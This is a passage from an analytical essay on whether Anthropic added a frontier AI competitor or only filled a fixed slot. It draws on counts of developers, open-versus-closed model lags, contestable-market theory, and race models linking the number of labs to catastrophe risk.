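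scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to handle the fact that labs release models at intervals. An analyst can match a trailing model to the nearest frontier model above it or the nearest one below it, or can fit smooth lines and compare those. Matching to real models makes the gap too short or too long. The blogger prefers smooth lines, which suit a question about long-run pace. For asking who could have stepped into a lab's place in a given month, a comparison with models that people could actually use seems better.

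Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate counts an open model as having caught up if chance could plausibly explain the remaining difference in scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months.

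The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Most of the Chinese labs in the count release open-weight models, so the count may make them look closer to the frontier than they are. If each Chinese lab were four months further behind than its score implies, Z.ai and MiniMax would drop off the twelve-month list for July 2026 and the total would fall from eleven to nine.

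An index with a single dimension can instead underrate Anthropic's models. A reader of the forum post pointed out that Epoch AI's own analysis of benchmark results had found a second dimension, besides general capability, on which Claude models stand out.

### Who entered and who left

On 15 March 2024, a day after GPT-4's first anniversary, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model that matched it. The twelve-month count had fallen to two, from about six at the end of 2023. The next table starts from that date, uses the twelve-month cut-off, and leaves out absences from the count of less than two months.

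| Developer | Came within twelve months | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Already there | Still there in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Already there, with Claude 3 Opus | Still there |
| Google | May 2024 | Still there |
| Meta | July 2024 | Dropped out in September 2025, returned in April 2026 |
| Mistral | July 2024 | Dropped out in September 2025 |
| Alibaba | September 2024 | Still there |
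| xAI, now part of SpaceX | December 2024 | Still there |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | Still there |
| Microsoft | December 2024, with Phi-4 | Dropped out in September 2025 |
| Moonshot | July 2025 | Still there |
| Z.ai | September 2025 | Still there |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Still there |
| Thinking Machines | July 2026 | Still there |

Inflection AI is absent because the index never scored it. The company released its first model, trained with about three times as much computing power as GPT-3, in June 2023. It effectively left the race in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

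Three developers left and two arrived during 2025, much as the fixed-slot model would predict, but the departures had little to do with the arrivals. Meta, Mistral and Microsoft dropped out on the same day, the first anniversary of OpenAI's reasoning models, because none had matched those models in a year. Meta was not short of resources, since at the end of 2025 its lab had more computing power than xAI, which was well ahead of it on the index. From January to July 2026, three developers joined or rejoined and none left.

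If Anthropic pushed anyone out, it was most likely Inflection, whose staff left within weeks of Claude 3 Opus taking first place. But they went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, so this was a large company absorbing a smaller rival and is weak evidence that Anthropic took Inflection's place.

Many new AI labs never appear in the count of frontier developers. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, has about 50 staff, and the forecasting company FutureSearch gives April 2031 as its median estimate of when the lab will reach the frontier. If the number of frontier slots is fixed, the existing labs could be keeping it out. The difficulty of building a frontier model explains its absence equally well, and the count would be the same under either explanation.

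### What forecasters expected

In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* By late 2025, 67 people had made a forecast, and their combined estimate was six labs. Metaculus displayed a range of 4.6 to 8.1 beside that estimate in *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023).

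A copy of that second question on the prediction market Manifold lists the labs that met its definition on 28 April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It also lists Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as labs that would qualify if they increased their training compute about tenfold. The definition therefore depended on how much computing power a lab used for training, regardless of what the resulting model could do. On a list of that kind, an increase from four labs to six over two and a half years would be modest.

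Two related questions show how far this kind of definition can depart from a capability index. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved as yes on 6 September 2023, the same day a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-180B, which scores 112 on Epoch AI's index, 14 points below GPT-4. Metaculus also resolved *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) as yes on 28 May 2024, when no Chinese model on the index had matched GPT-4, then 14 months old.

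By the index, there were two, three or eight frontier developers at the end of 2025, depending on the cut-off. The forecast of six is between the two higher counts.

### More places in a growing market

The number of labs that meet a fixed standard will almost always rise, because everyone's models improve. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) reported that six labs had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from two in early June. The other four were existing labs that had been a little below 50. Artificial Analysis also found that one or two labs had held the frontier of its index for most of the time since late 2022.

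Model counts show the same contrast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act by the end of 2028. It forecasts that only 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, with little change from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that in a typical year since 2010, three notable models used more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest. That number had grown by about 11 percent a year, more slowly than the number of notable models overall, though the trend was weak. These findings give some support to the idea of fixed slots, but both studies count models, and one company may produce several.

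Even a clear rise in the number of developers would not refute the fixed-slot model, which fixes the number only for a given market size and entry cost. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on AI grew by a factor of 5.4 in a year. Costs are rising quickly too. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Under the square-root rule from the simple version of Sutton's theory, a market with just enough room for four firms would still have room for only four if spending grew by a factor of 5.4 and entry costs grew fourfold. If entry costs grew threefold, it would have room for five. Whether room has opened for another developer therefore depends on the cost of entry, which nobody has measured well.

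State support helps sustain the Chinese labs, and profit explains little about how many there are. Five of the eleven developers on the twelve-month list for July 2026 are Chinese, but according to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Removing Anthropic from the record

Estimating Anthropic's effect by deleting it from the data and recounting can be misleading, because removing a strong lab lowers the bar for the others and can make the frontier look more crowded. At the end of 2024, six developers, including Anthropic, were within six months of the frontier. Without Anthropic and its models, the count rises to seven. The six-month standard falls from 130 points, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 128.8, set by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Alibaba and Meta had both passed that lower score.

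This exercise would mislead even if the arithmetic had come out the other way, because it holds every other lab's models and release dates fixed. That assumes nobody else would have gained Anthropic's staff, chips or customers, which amounts to assuming the additive model. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the founders had stayed at OpenAI.

The fixed-slot model would gain support if labs tended to fail soon after a newcomer arrived, and if their investors, customers or computing contracts went to that newcomer. A steady count at every cut-off would also support it, provided that the market and the cost of entry had grown at the same rate. The additive model would gain support if the count rose at every cut-off after a founding and the existing labs kept up their pace.

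The number of frontier developers around the time Anthropic reached the frontier somewhat supports the additive model. Before Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024, OpenAI was the only developer within three months of the frontier. Afterwards there were two, and by the end of June Google had become the third, with no developer having dropped out. By December the count was back to one, but only because OpenAI's reasoning models had advanced the frontier faster than the others could follow. Anthropic and Google were both still training large models.

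Someone who believes there is room for only a fixed number of frontier developers could argue that the new lab displaced a team that failed to raise money or never formed. Such a team would not appear on any list of released models.

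## How quickly followers catch up, and whether a vacated position would be taken

The free-entry model predicts how many firms an industry will settle on, but not how long that takes. The replacement argument depends heavily on this delay. Lab E would have been nearly a full substitute for Anthropic if it had reached the frontier a month after Anthropic did, but hardly one at all if it had needed five more years. Economists call the ease with which outsiders can enter a market its contestability.

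### What makes a market contestable

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory of contestable markets in a 1982 book. Baumol summarised it in a lecture to American economists, *Contestable Markets* (1982). He defined a contestable market as one in which "entry is absolutely free, and exit is absolutely costless".

Free entry in this sense means that newcomers have no disadvantage, though entering can still be expensive. They can use the same methods as the established firms, customers think their product is as good, and they can judge whether entry would be profitable by the prices those firms charged before they arrived. Costless exit means that a firm can sell or reuse everything it bought, with no loss beyond ordinary wear.

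Suppose one airline serves a route and charges high fares. A rival with a spare plane can fly the route a little more cheaply, collect the profit, and move the plane elsewhere once the first airline cuts its fares. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. If the first airline expects this, it will keep its fares low from the start, so the rival may never appear. A contestable market, meaning one open to this kind of entry, can therefore go years with a single firm and no new entrants, yet gain a replacement almost at once if that firm leaves.

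A perfectly contestable market is the purest form of the fixed-slot model. Baumol and Lee (1991) explain in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development* that if fifteen firms can supply such a market most cheaply, it will have exactly fifteen.

Baumol offered the theory as a benchmark and thought that few real markets, if any, fully met it. By 1991 researchers had found that ocean freight was highly contestable, but that passenger airlines were much less so than they had believed when the United States deregulated the industry. Real entry takes time, and established firms can use that time to cut prices or advertise. Baumol and Lee also report that economists disagreed about whether small barriers matter. Some argued that even a slight departure from the ideal could change firms' behaviour a lot, while others found only slight effects.

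### Frontier AI against each condition

Many customers can switch easily. On OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models, a software developer can change models by editing one string of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the model versions sold there between 2024 and 2026. After its launch period, the typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of what it lost.

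In the same data, prices come close to meeting Baumol's condition. Developers changed a version's list price in only 3.5 percent of weeks, so a newcomer can expect existing models to cost about the same after it arrives. Established labs respond by releasing better models instead. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models of four developers each faced between 48 and 74 comparable releases from rivals over their lives, or more than one a fortnight.

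OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts and tested systems don't appear in the data and probably switch more slowly.

Newcomers do worse on methods and resources. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) disputed a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real protection from competitors. They found large barriers to building the most capable models, including the cost of training and shortages of data, skilled staff and computing power. They thought this part of the market tended towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone most cheaply, but they expected intense competition behind the frontier. Several labs have led since then, so the monopoly has not arrived, but their distinction between the frontier and the rest of the market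 has held up well.

Leaders can also raise the barrier to entry on purpose. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses a formal model to show that an established developer can keep a rival out by sharing less of its technology, and can then charge a monopoly price. But if the cost of entry is below a certain level, a rival enters profitably even if the leader shares nothing.

Frontier AI fails the exit condition most clearly. A lab that gives up can find other users for its chips, as SpaceX did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but it cannot recover most of what it spent on models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between three quarters and six sevenths of a developer's investment in new versions only replaces value that its older versions have lost. The know-how a lab carries from one model to the next lasts longer but still loses around 40 to 50 percent of its value each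 year. Fast turnover lets a newcomer win customers within weeks, but it also destroys the newcomer's investment within months, so hit-and-run entry makes little sense.

High sunk costs don't rule out replacement, since firms in the free-entry model also pay a cost they can't recover. But these costs mean that a company will enter only if it expects years of profit, and that no one keeps an unused frontier lab ready to take a vacated position.

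### From founding to the frontier

According to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot all formed between 2021 and 2023. The table covers the developers that came within twelve months of the frontier on Epoch AI's index and shows how long each took. It starts in March 2024, when GPT-4 had been out for a year and that standard became much harder to meet.

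| Developer | Founded | Came within twelve months | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | July 2024 | 15 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | December 2024 | 17 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | July 2026 | 17 months |
| xAI | March 2023 | December 2024 | 21 months |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | July 2025 | 28 months |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | March 2024 | About 3 years |
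| MiniMax | December 2021 | February 2026 | 50 months |
| Z.ai | 2019 | September 2025 | About 6 years |

The three oldest companies took the longest. Later starters had more published work to learn from and could raise money more easily after ChatGPT, so these times are a poor guide to how fast a lab E founded in 2021 would have moved. Anthropic's time also includes months when it had a working model and chose not to release it.

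DeepSeek and xAI both came close to the leading developers, but xAI used far more computing power and got closer. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, about matched GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored level with OpenAI's o3, then three months old. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are rough for xAI, training Grok 4 took about 150 times as much computing power as training DeepSeek-V3. Both companies had advantages from the start, since xAI had Elon Musk's money and fame, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of Nvidia chips.

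The table includes only labs that succeeded. 01.AI qualified at the end of 2023 but has not done so since GPT-4 became the standard. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has not released a model. A founder who tries to fill a vacated position will therefore probably need longer than the successful labs did, and may never catch up.

These delays limit the displacement fraction, *d*. If a new company needs 21 months to fill a vacant place, as xAI did, *d* is at most 0.125 over the first two years and 0.65 over five.

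### The lag in 2026

Developers already in the field need much less time to catch up. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

Raschka (2026) made a later comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first closed model to reach the same score and counted the days between the two releases. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when its lag, counted to that date, was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.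 Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year.

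Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted from a similar chart that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka found that the best open model was then still 93 days behind.

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On the networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help, it was nearly seven months behind. During most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7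 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

### Signs that the leaders are pulling away

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that it could not predict from its earlier measurements whether open models would repeat those jumps.

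In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models. The Decoder linked the result to allegations that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on another developer's outputs. If it did, copying may have improved the model's general scores more than its ability to break into systems. But the House chairs reported that by September another open model could build attack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been released five months earlier.

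IBTimes UK reported that on 10 November 2026 Musk, who owns xAI, said its forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The admission is credible because Musk had reason to praise his own model. It also matters because xAI has more computing power than almost any other follower and still hasn't held a place at the top. Musk's prediction that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months is less credible, since it also advertises a product. One remark about one model doesn't show whether xAI is further behind than it was a year earlier.

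The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed labs keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that the gap could grow because a closed lab can keep training its models on user feedback, whereas the developer of an open model may never see how others use it. The newsletter treats the long-run gap mainly as an economic question, since a developer needs revenue to keep investing.

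The measurements disagree about whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average lag grew by a month, while AISI's shrank by two or three. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but on Raschka's index Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than R1 had been. Release dates also add noise. Z.ai released new versions of its main model in February, June and August 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), and each one could shorten the gap in a day. So far, the evidence that followers have failed to catch up is stronger than the evidence that they are falling further behind.

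### Why following costs less than leading

A leader spends most of its research budget finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went on the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. A follower that knew exactly which methods had succeeded could, in principle, pay for little more than the final runs.

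Followers learn what works by reading papers, hearing rumours, and studying a rival's model to guess how its developer built it. They can also train on that model's answers. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. When DeepSeek built R1, OpenAI had not published its method for training reasoning models, but its o1 model had shown that a method existed.

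The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability also falls with time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it drops by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that took 100 units of computing power could be matched six months later with 58 units at the slow end, or 13 at the fast end. For example, DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored seven points higher on Epoch AI's index with less than a sixth of the training computing power.

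If followers mostly copy, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs than a leader does. Denain and Wu tested this on two Chinese companies that had published their accounts. MiniMax's share was 22.6 percent, which fits this prediction, but it falls to about 12 percent without the company's video models. Z.ai's was 12.3 percent, close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the estimates are uncertain.

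Even so, both followers used more than three quarters of their research computing on something other than final training runs. They may have been generating training data or repeating experiments that others had already done, but they were doing more than running a leader's recipe. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent at least 23 times as much as either.

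### Copying a leader and replacing one

Followers are only a few months behind the frontier. If they are progressing independently, one of them would fill a vacated position there within a few months. It could take longer if they are copying the leader, because the leader's departure would also remove what they copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the two in a model of a leading country and a follower. In each month:

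follower's progress = its own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is the progress the follower gains from the leader, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that this progress closes each month. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader then stops, the follower needs twelve months to close the six-month gap, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the leader had never existed, the follower would initially have progressed about a fifth as fast.

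These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the six months and the twelve from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and derived the 81 percent from them. A variation on the example is more useful for judging real labs. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up with the halted leader in 4.4 months instead of twelve. So to estimate how soon a developer with a measured lag of four months could take over, one also has to know how much of its progress is its own and what resources it has.

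Anthropic is one of several leaders, so its absence would be less disruptive than Gan's example suggests. Followers could still copy OpenAI and Google, but their lag would be much the same whether or not anyone had replaced Anthropic's contribution. Suppose the leading labs together advance the frontier by 12 points a year, and a follower stays four months, or 4 points, behind. If Anthropic had never existed and nobody made up for its work, the frontier might advance by only 9 points a year. The follower could still be four months behind, which would now be 3 points, but after two years its model would be 5 points worse than if Anthropic had existed.

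Contestability theory does not help here because it takes the available technology as given. Baumol and Lee point out that free entry and exit don't solve the free-rider problem, in which firms spend too little on inventions that others can copy. Other firms might quickly replace a firm's sales of current models without replacing the research that would have led to later ones.

Moonshot and the other Chinese followers are also already in the race, and if Anthropic left, export controls would keep them from getting most of its chips. OpenAI and Google could use those chips and make new advances themselves, so they are better placed than any follower to take over Anthropic's work, though the frontier would still have one fewer developer.

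The evidence that a follower could truly replace a leader would be stronger if the follower had made important advances first and the leaders had then copied them. DeepSeek-R1 partly meets this standard, because DeepSeek worked out and published a method that OpenAI had kept secret. But DeepSeek did so only after OpenAI had shown that the effort would succeed, and a leader has to spend the money before anyone knows whether it will.

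## What one more competitor does to risk

If Anthropic is an extra competitor, how much danger it adds depends largely on how the other developers respond, and nobody has measured this. Researchers have built mathematical models instead. Four of these models cover changes in the number of competitors, and their results differ on whether adding one makes a catastrophe more likely. Their percentages come from invented inputs, so the models are mainly useful for showing which conditions lead to which answer.

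### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.3. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk, because those teams never finish.

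When no team knows how able it or anyone else is, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The symbols mean:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- μ is the highest ability a team can have. Each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

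The formula comes from weighing what a team gains by cutting its precautions against the danger this adds. A small cut raises the team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. With precautions at *s*, winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. The added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the added danger balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). A new competitor doesn't change the gain from cutting precautions, but it makes each team less likely to win, so each team worries less about the danger its own cuts create.

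With μ at 1 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from three teams to four raises the risk from 33 to 50 percent. The next table keeps enmity at 0.5 and adds two cases, one where each team knows only its own ability and one where every team knows all the teams' abilities.

| Teams | μ = 1: nobody knows | μ = 1: each knows its own | μ = 1: all know all | μ = 3: nobody knows | μ = 3: each knows its own | μ = 3: all know all |
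|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 8.3% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0% | 7.4% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% | 0% | 9.6% | 28.2% |

In one column, where each team knows only its own ability and μ = 3, adding a third team lowers the risk from 8.3 to 7.4 percent. Weak teams are the ones that cut corners on safety in this case, and they are less likely to win when more teams compete. Adding a fourth team raises the risk again.

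Frontier developers know a good deal about each other's capabilities because outsiders test every model they release. Their situation is closest to the modeled race in which every team knows every team's capabilities, though the fit is imperfect because labs also have unreleased models. In that race, each extra team adds risk because the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, and a crowded field makes a close finish more likely. Race models differ on whether such knowledge is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* found the least risk when no team knew any team's capabilities, even its own, whereas *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of a later model, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least early on. It also warns against relying too heavily on any single race model, including the one it summarizes.

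### Why two competitors can be worse than four

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion: a lone developer is the safest, two competitors are the most dangerous, and each further competitor makes everyone more careful.

Each player in this model decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the least restrained player. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and more powerful technology gives a player a better chance of winning.

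All the players end up with the same restrictions, set by the player that most wants to win. A player more cautious than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match.

The number of players, *N*, matters because the benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This is the 1/*N* chance that a given player wins multiplied by the (*N* − 1)/*N* chance that someone else does. A small edge helps most between two equal players, who each have an even chance of winning, and much less in a field of ten, where a slightly stronger player will still probably lose. The term is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", so the loss from a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of players.

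Suppose a player's chance of winning is proportional to its power, the risk of catastrophe rises steadily with power, and the player keenest to win values winning half as much as it fears a catastrophe. In the safest stable outcome, the risk is 9.1 percent with two players, 8.7 percent with three and 7.7 percent with four. Total recklessness is also always stable, because no player gains by being the only one to hold back. If a small edge is almost certain to decide the contest, total recklessness is the only stable outcome, however many players there are.

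This model's results favor the founders of a fourth lab. If their lab, D, is no keener to win than its rivals, the risk falls from 8.7 to 7.7 percent. If another lab, E, enters instead and values winning as much as it fears a catastrophe, the risk rises to 13.0 percent. D ends up exactly as reckless as its rivals, so the risk falls only because the contest has more competitors.

The result also assumes that all the labs face the same danger threshold, so an extra lab brings no separate chance of an accident. That is reasonable if a certain degree of AI autonomy is unsafe for anyone to allow, but less so if a catastrophe could come from one lab's faulty training run or poor security. If each of three labs has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 14.3 percent. A fourth lab with the same risk would raise it to 18.5 percent. A more careful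 fourth lab, with a 2 percent chance, would raise it to 16.0 percent instead.

### The same chips in more hands

A year later, Polborn co-authored a model in which more firms make the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but slows the firm down.

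When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift part of it from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that the race becomes riskier with more firms because they "try to outpace one another".

A fixed supply of chips therefore doesn't make a new lab harmless. If three labs each have 30 units of computing power and devote half of it to safety, safety work gets 45 of the 90 units. Suppose a fourth lab takes all its chips from the others, leaving each of the four with 22.5 units. If the added competition leads each lab to cut its safety share from 50 to 40 percent, safety work would fall to 36 units and work on speed would gain 9. Compute displacement is 1 in this example, but the race still becomes faster and less safe.

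The number of firms also affects whether racing makes sense. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain on average from achieving AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is a commercial version of the replacement argument, and in the model every firm can correctly reason this way about its own choice.

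Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety reverses once the market passes the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can work on both safety and capabilities. A new lab that pushed the market past that number would do harm beyond its own racing, because later growth in the chip supply would then reduce safety instead of improving it.

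### A third lab and a fourth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own computing power, and a newcomer takes none from the others. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety and chooses how much of the rest to use to make its models more capable. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

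A lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Adding labs raises the amount it must remove, for two reasons. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger, which shrinks as the field grows, and each new rival is one more competitor that a lab with a head start can beat to the prize.

| Racing labs | Reduction in accumulated danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
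|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk, but the fourth adds only 6 because by then every lab is spending all it can on capability research. A fifth adds no further risk for the same reason.

Gan took the 75 percent risk for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the reward for speed so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The table therefore assumes a very dangerous race and shows how the risk changes with the number of labs. Under a rule that set the same pace for all three, the risk would be 6 percent. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the gap between racing and the rule would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21, and one more lab would presumably matter less too.

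The table also assumes that, at a given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it has. Gan tried assuming instead that each lab carries a fixed amount of danger. Labs may then slow down as more join, but total risk still rose with each lab added, from one to five.

In the same model, if one of the three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that would follow if a rule imposed the same restraint on every lab. If the lab instead spends 10 percent of its computing power on capability research, the risk falls to 68 percent.

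These figures allow a rough comparison of the fixed-slot and additive models. Suppose that in both models the third lab is careful and spends 10 percent of its computing power on capability research. In the fixed-slot model, lab E would otherwise have raced in its place, so the careful lab lowers the risk from 75 to 68 percent. In the additive model, nobody would have taken its place, so it raises the risk from 53 to 68 percent, or by a few points less if each lab carries a fixed amount of danger.

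In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down too or speed up, depending on the number of labs and on how the prize compares with what each lab is worth without it. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times that value, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. So the more labs there are, the harder it is for one lab to get the others to slow down by doing so first.

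### Why the models disagree

The four models hold different things constant when a lab joins.

| Model | What a lab gives up for speed or power | What stays the same when a lab joins | Effect of one more identical lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own precautions | The range of ability and the enmity between teams | Usually more risk; less if teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot |
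| Polborn | Restrictions on its technology | A danger line that all players share | Less risk beyond two players, unless they value winning more than they fear catastrophe |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for safety | The industry's total resources | More risk |
| Gan | Time for safety research | Each lab's own computing power | More risk, until labs can go no faster |

Armstrong's model and Polborn's disagree mainly about how a crowded field affects a player's caution. In Armstrong's, a team's shortcuts are dangerous only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful as its chance of winning falls. In Polborn's, a reckless player can kill everyone even if it would have lost, so its fear of a catastrophe stays the same as its hope of winning fades. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a lab in fourth place could cause a disaster. If it could, Polborn has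 identified a real reason for caution, but Polborn's model leaves out that the lab is also an extra source of accidents.

Gan's assumption about computing power seems to fit Anthropic better than the assumption of a fixed pool, because rivals probably lose much less computing power than Anthropic gains. Both assumptions suggest that an additional lab increases risk.

All four models also simplify how labs react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. The firms face danger only when the more capable one gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, they always race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can keep to the pace of safety knowledge without any agreement. At intermediate levels, either can happen. This restraint is harder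 to sustain if a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before the other responds. The model doesn't directly cover the effect of a third firm, but it shows that a rival's arrival need not start a race if both firms think the danger is great enough.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early when being first is valuable, but can also lead them to hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Frontier developers' rapid releases suggest that deploying too early is more common at present.

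### How careful a newcomer has to be

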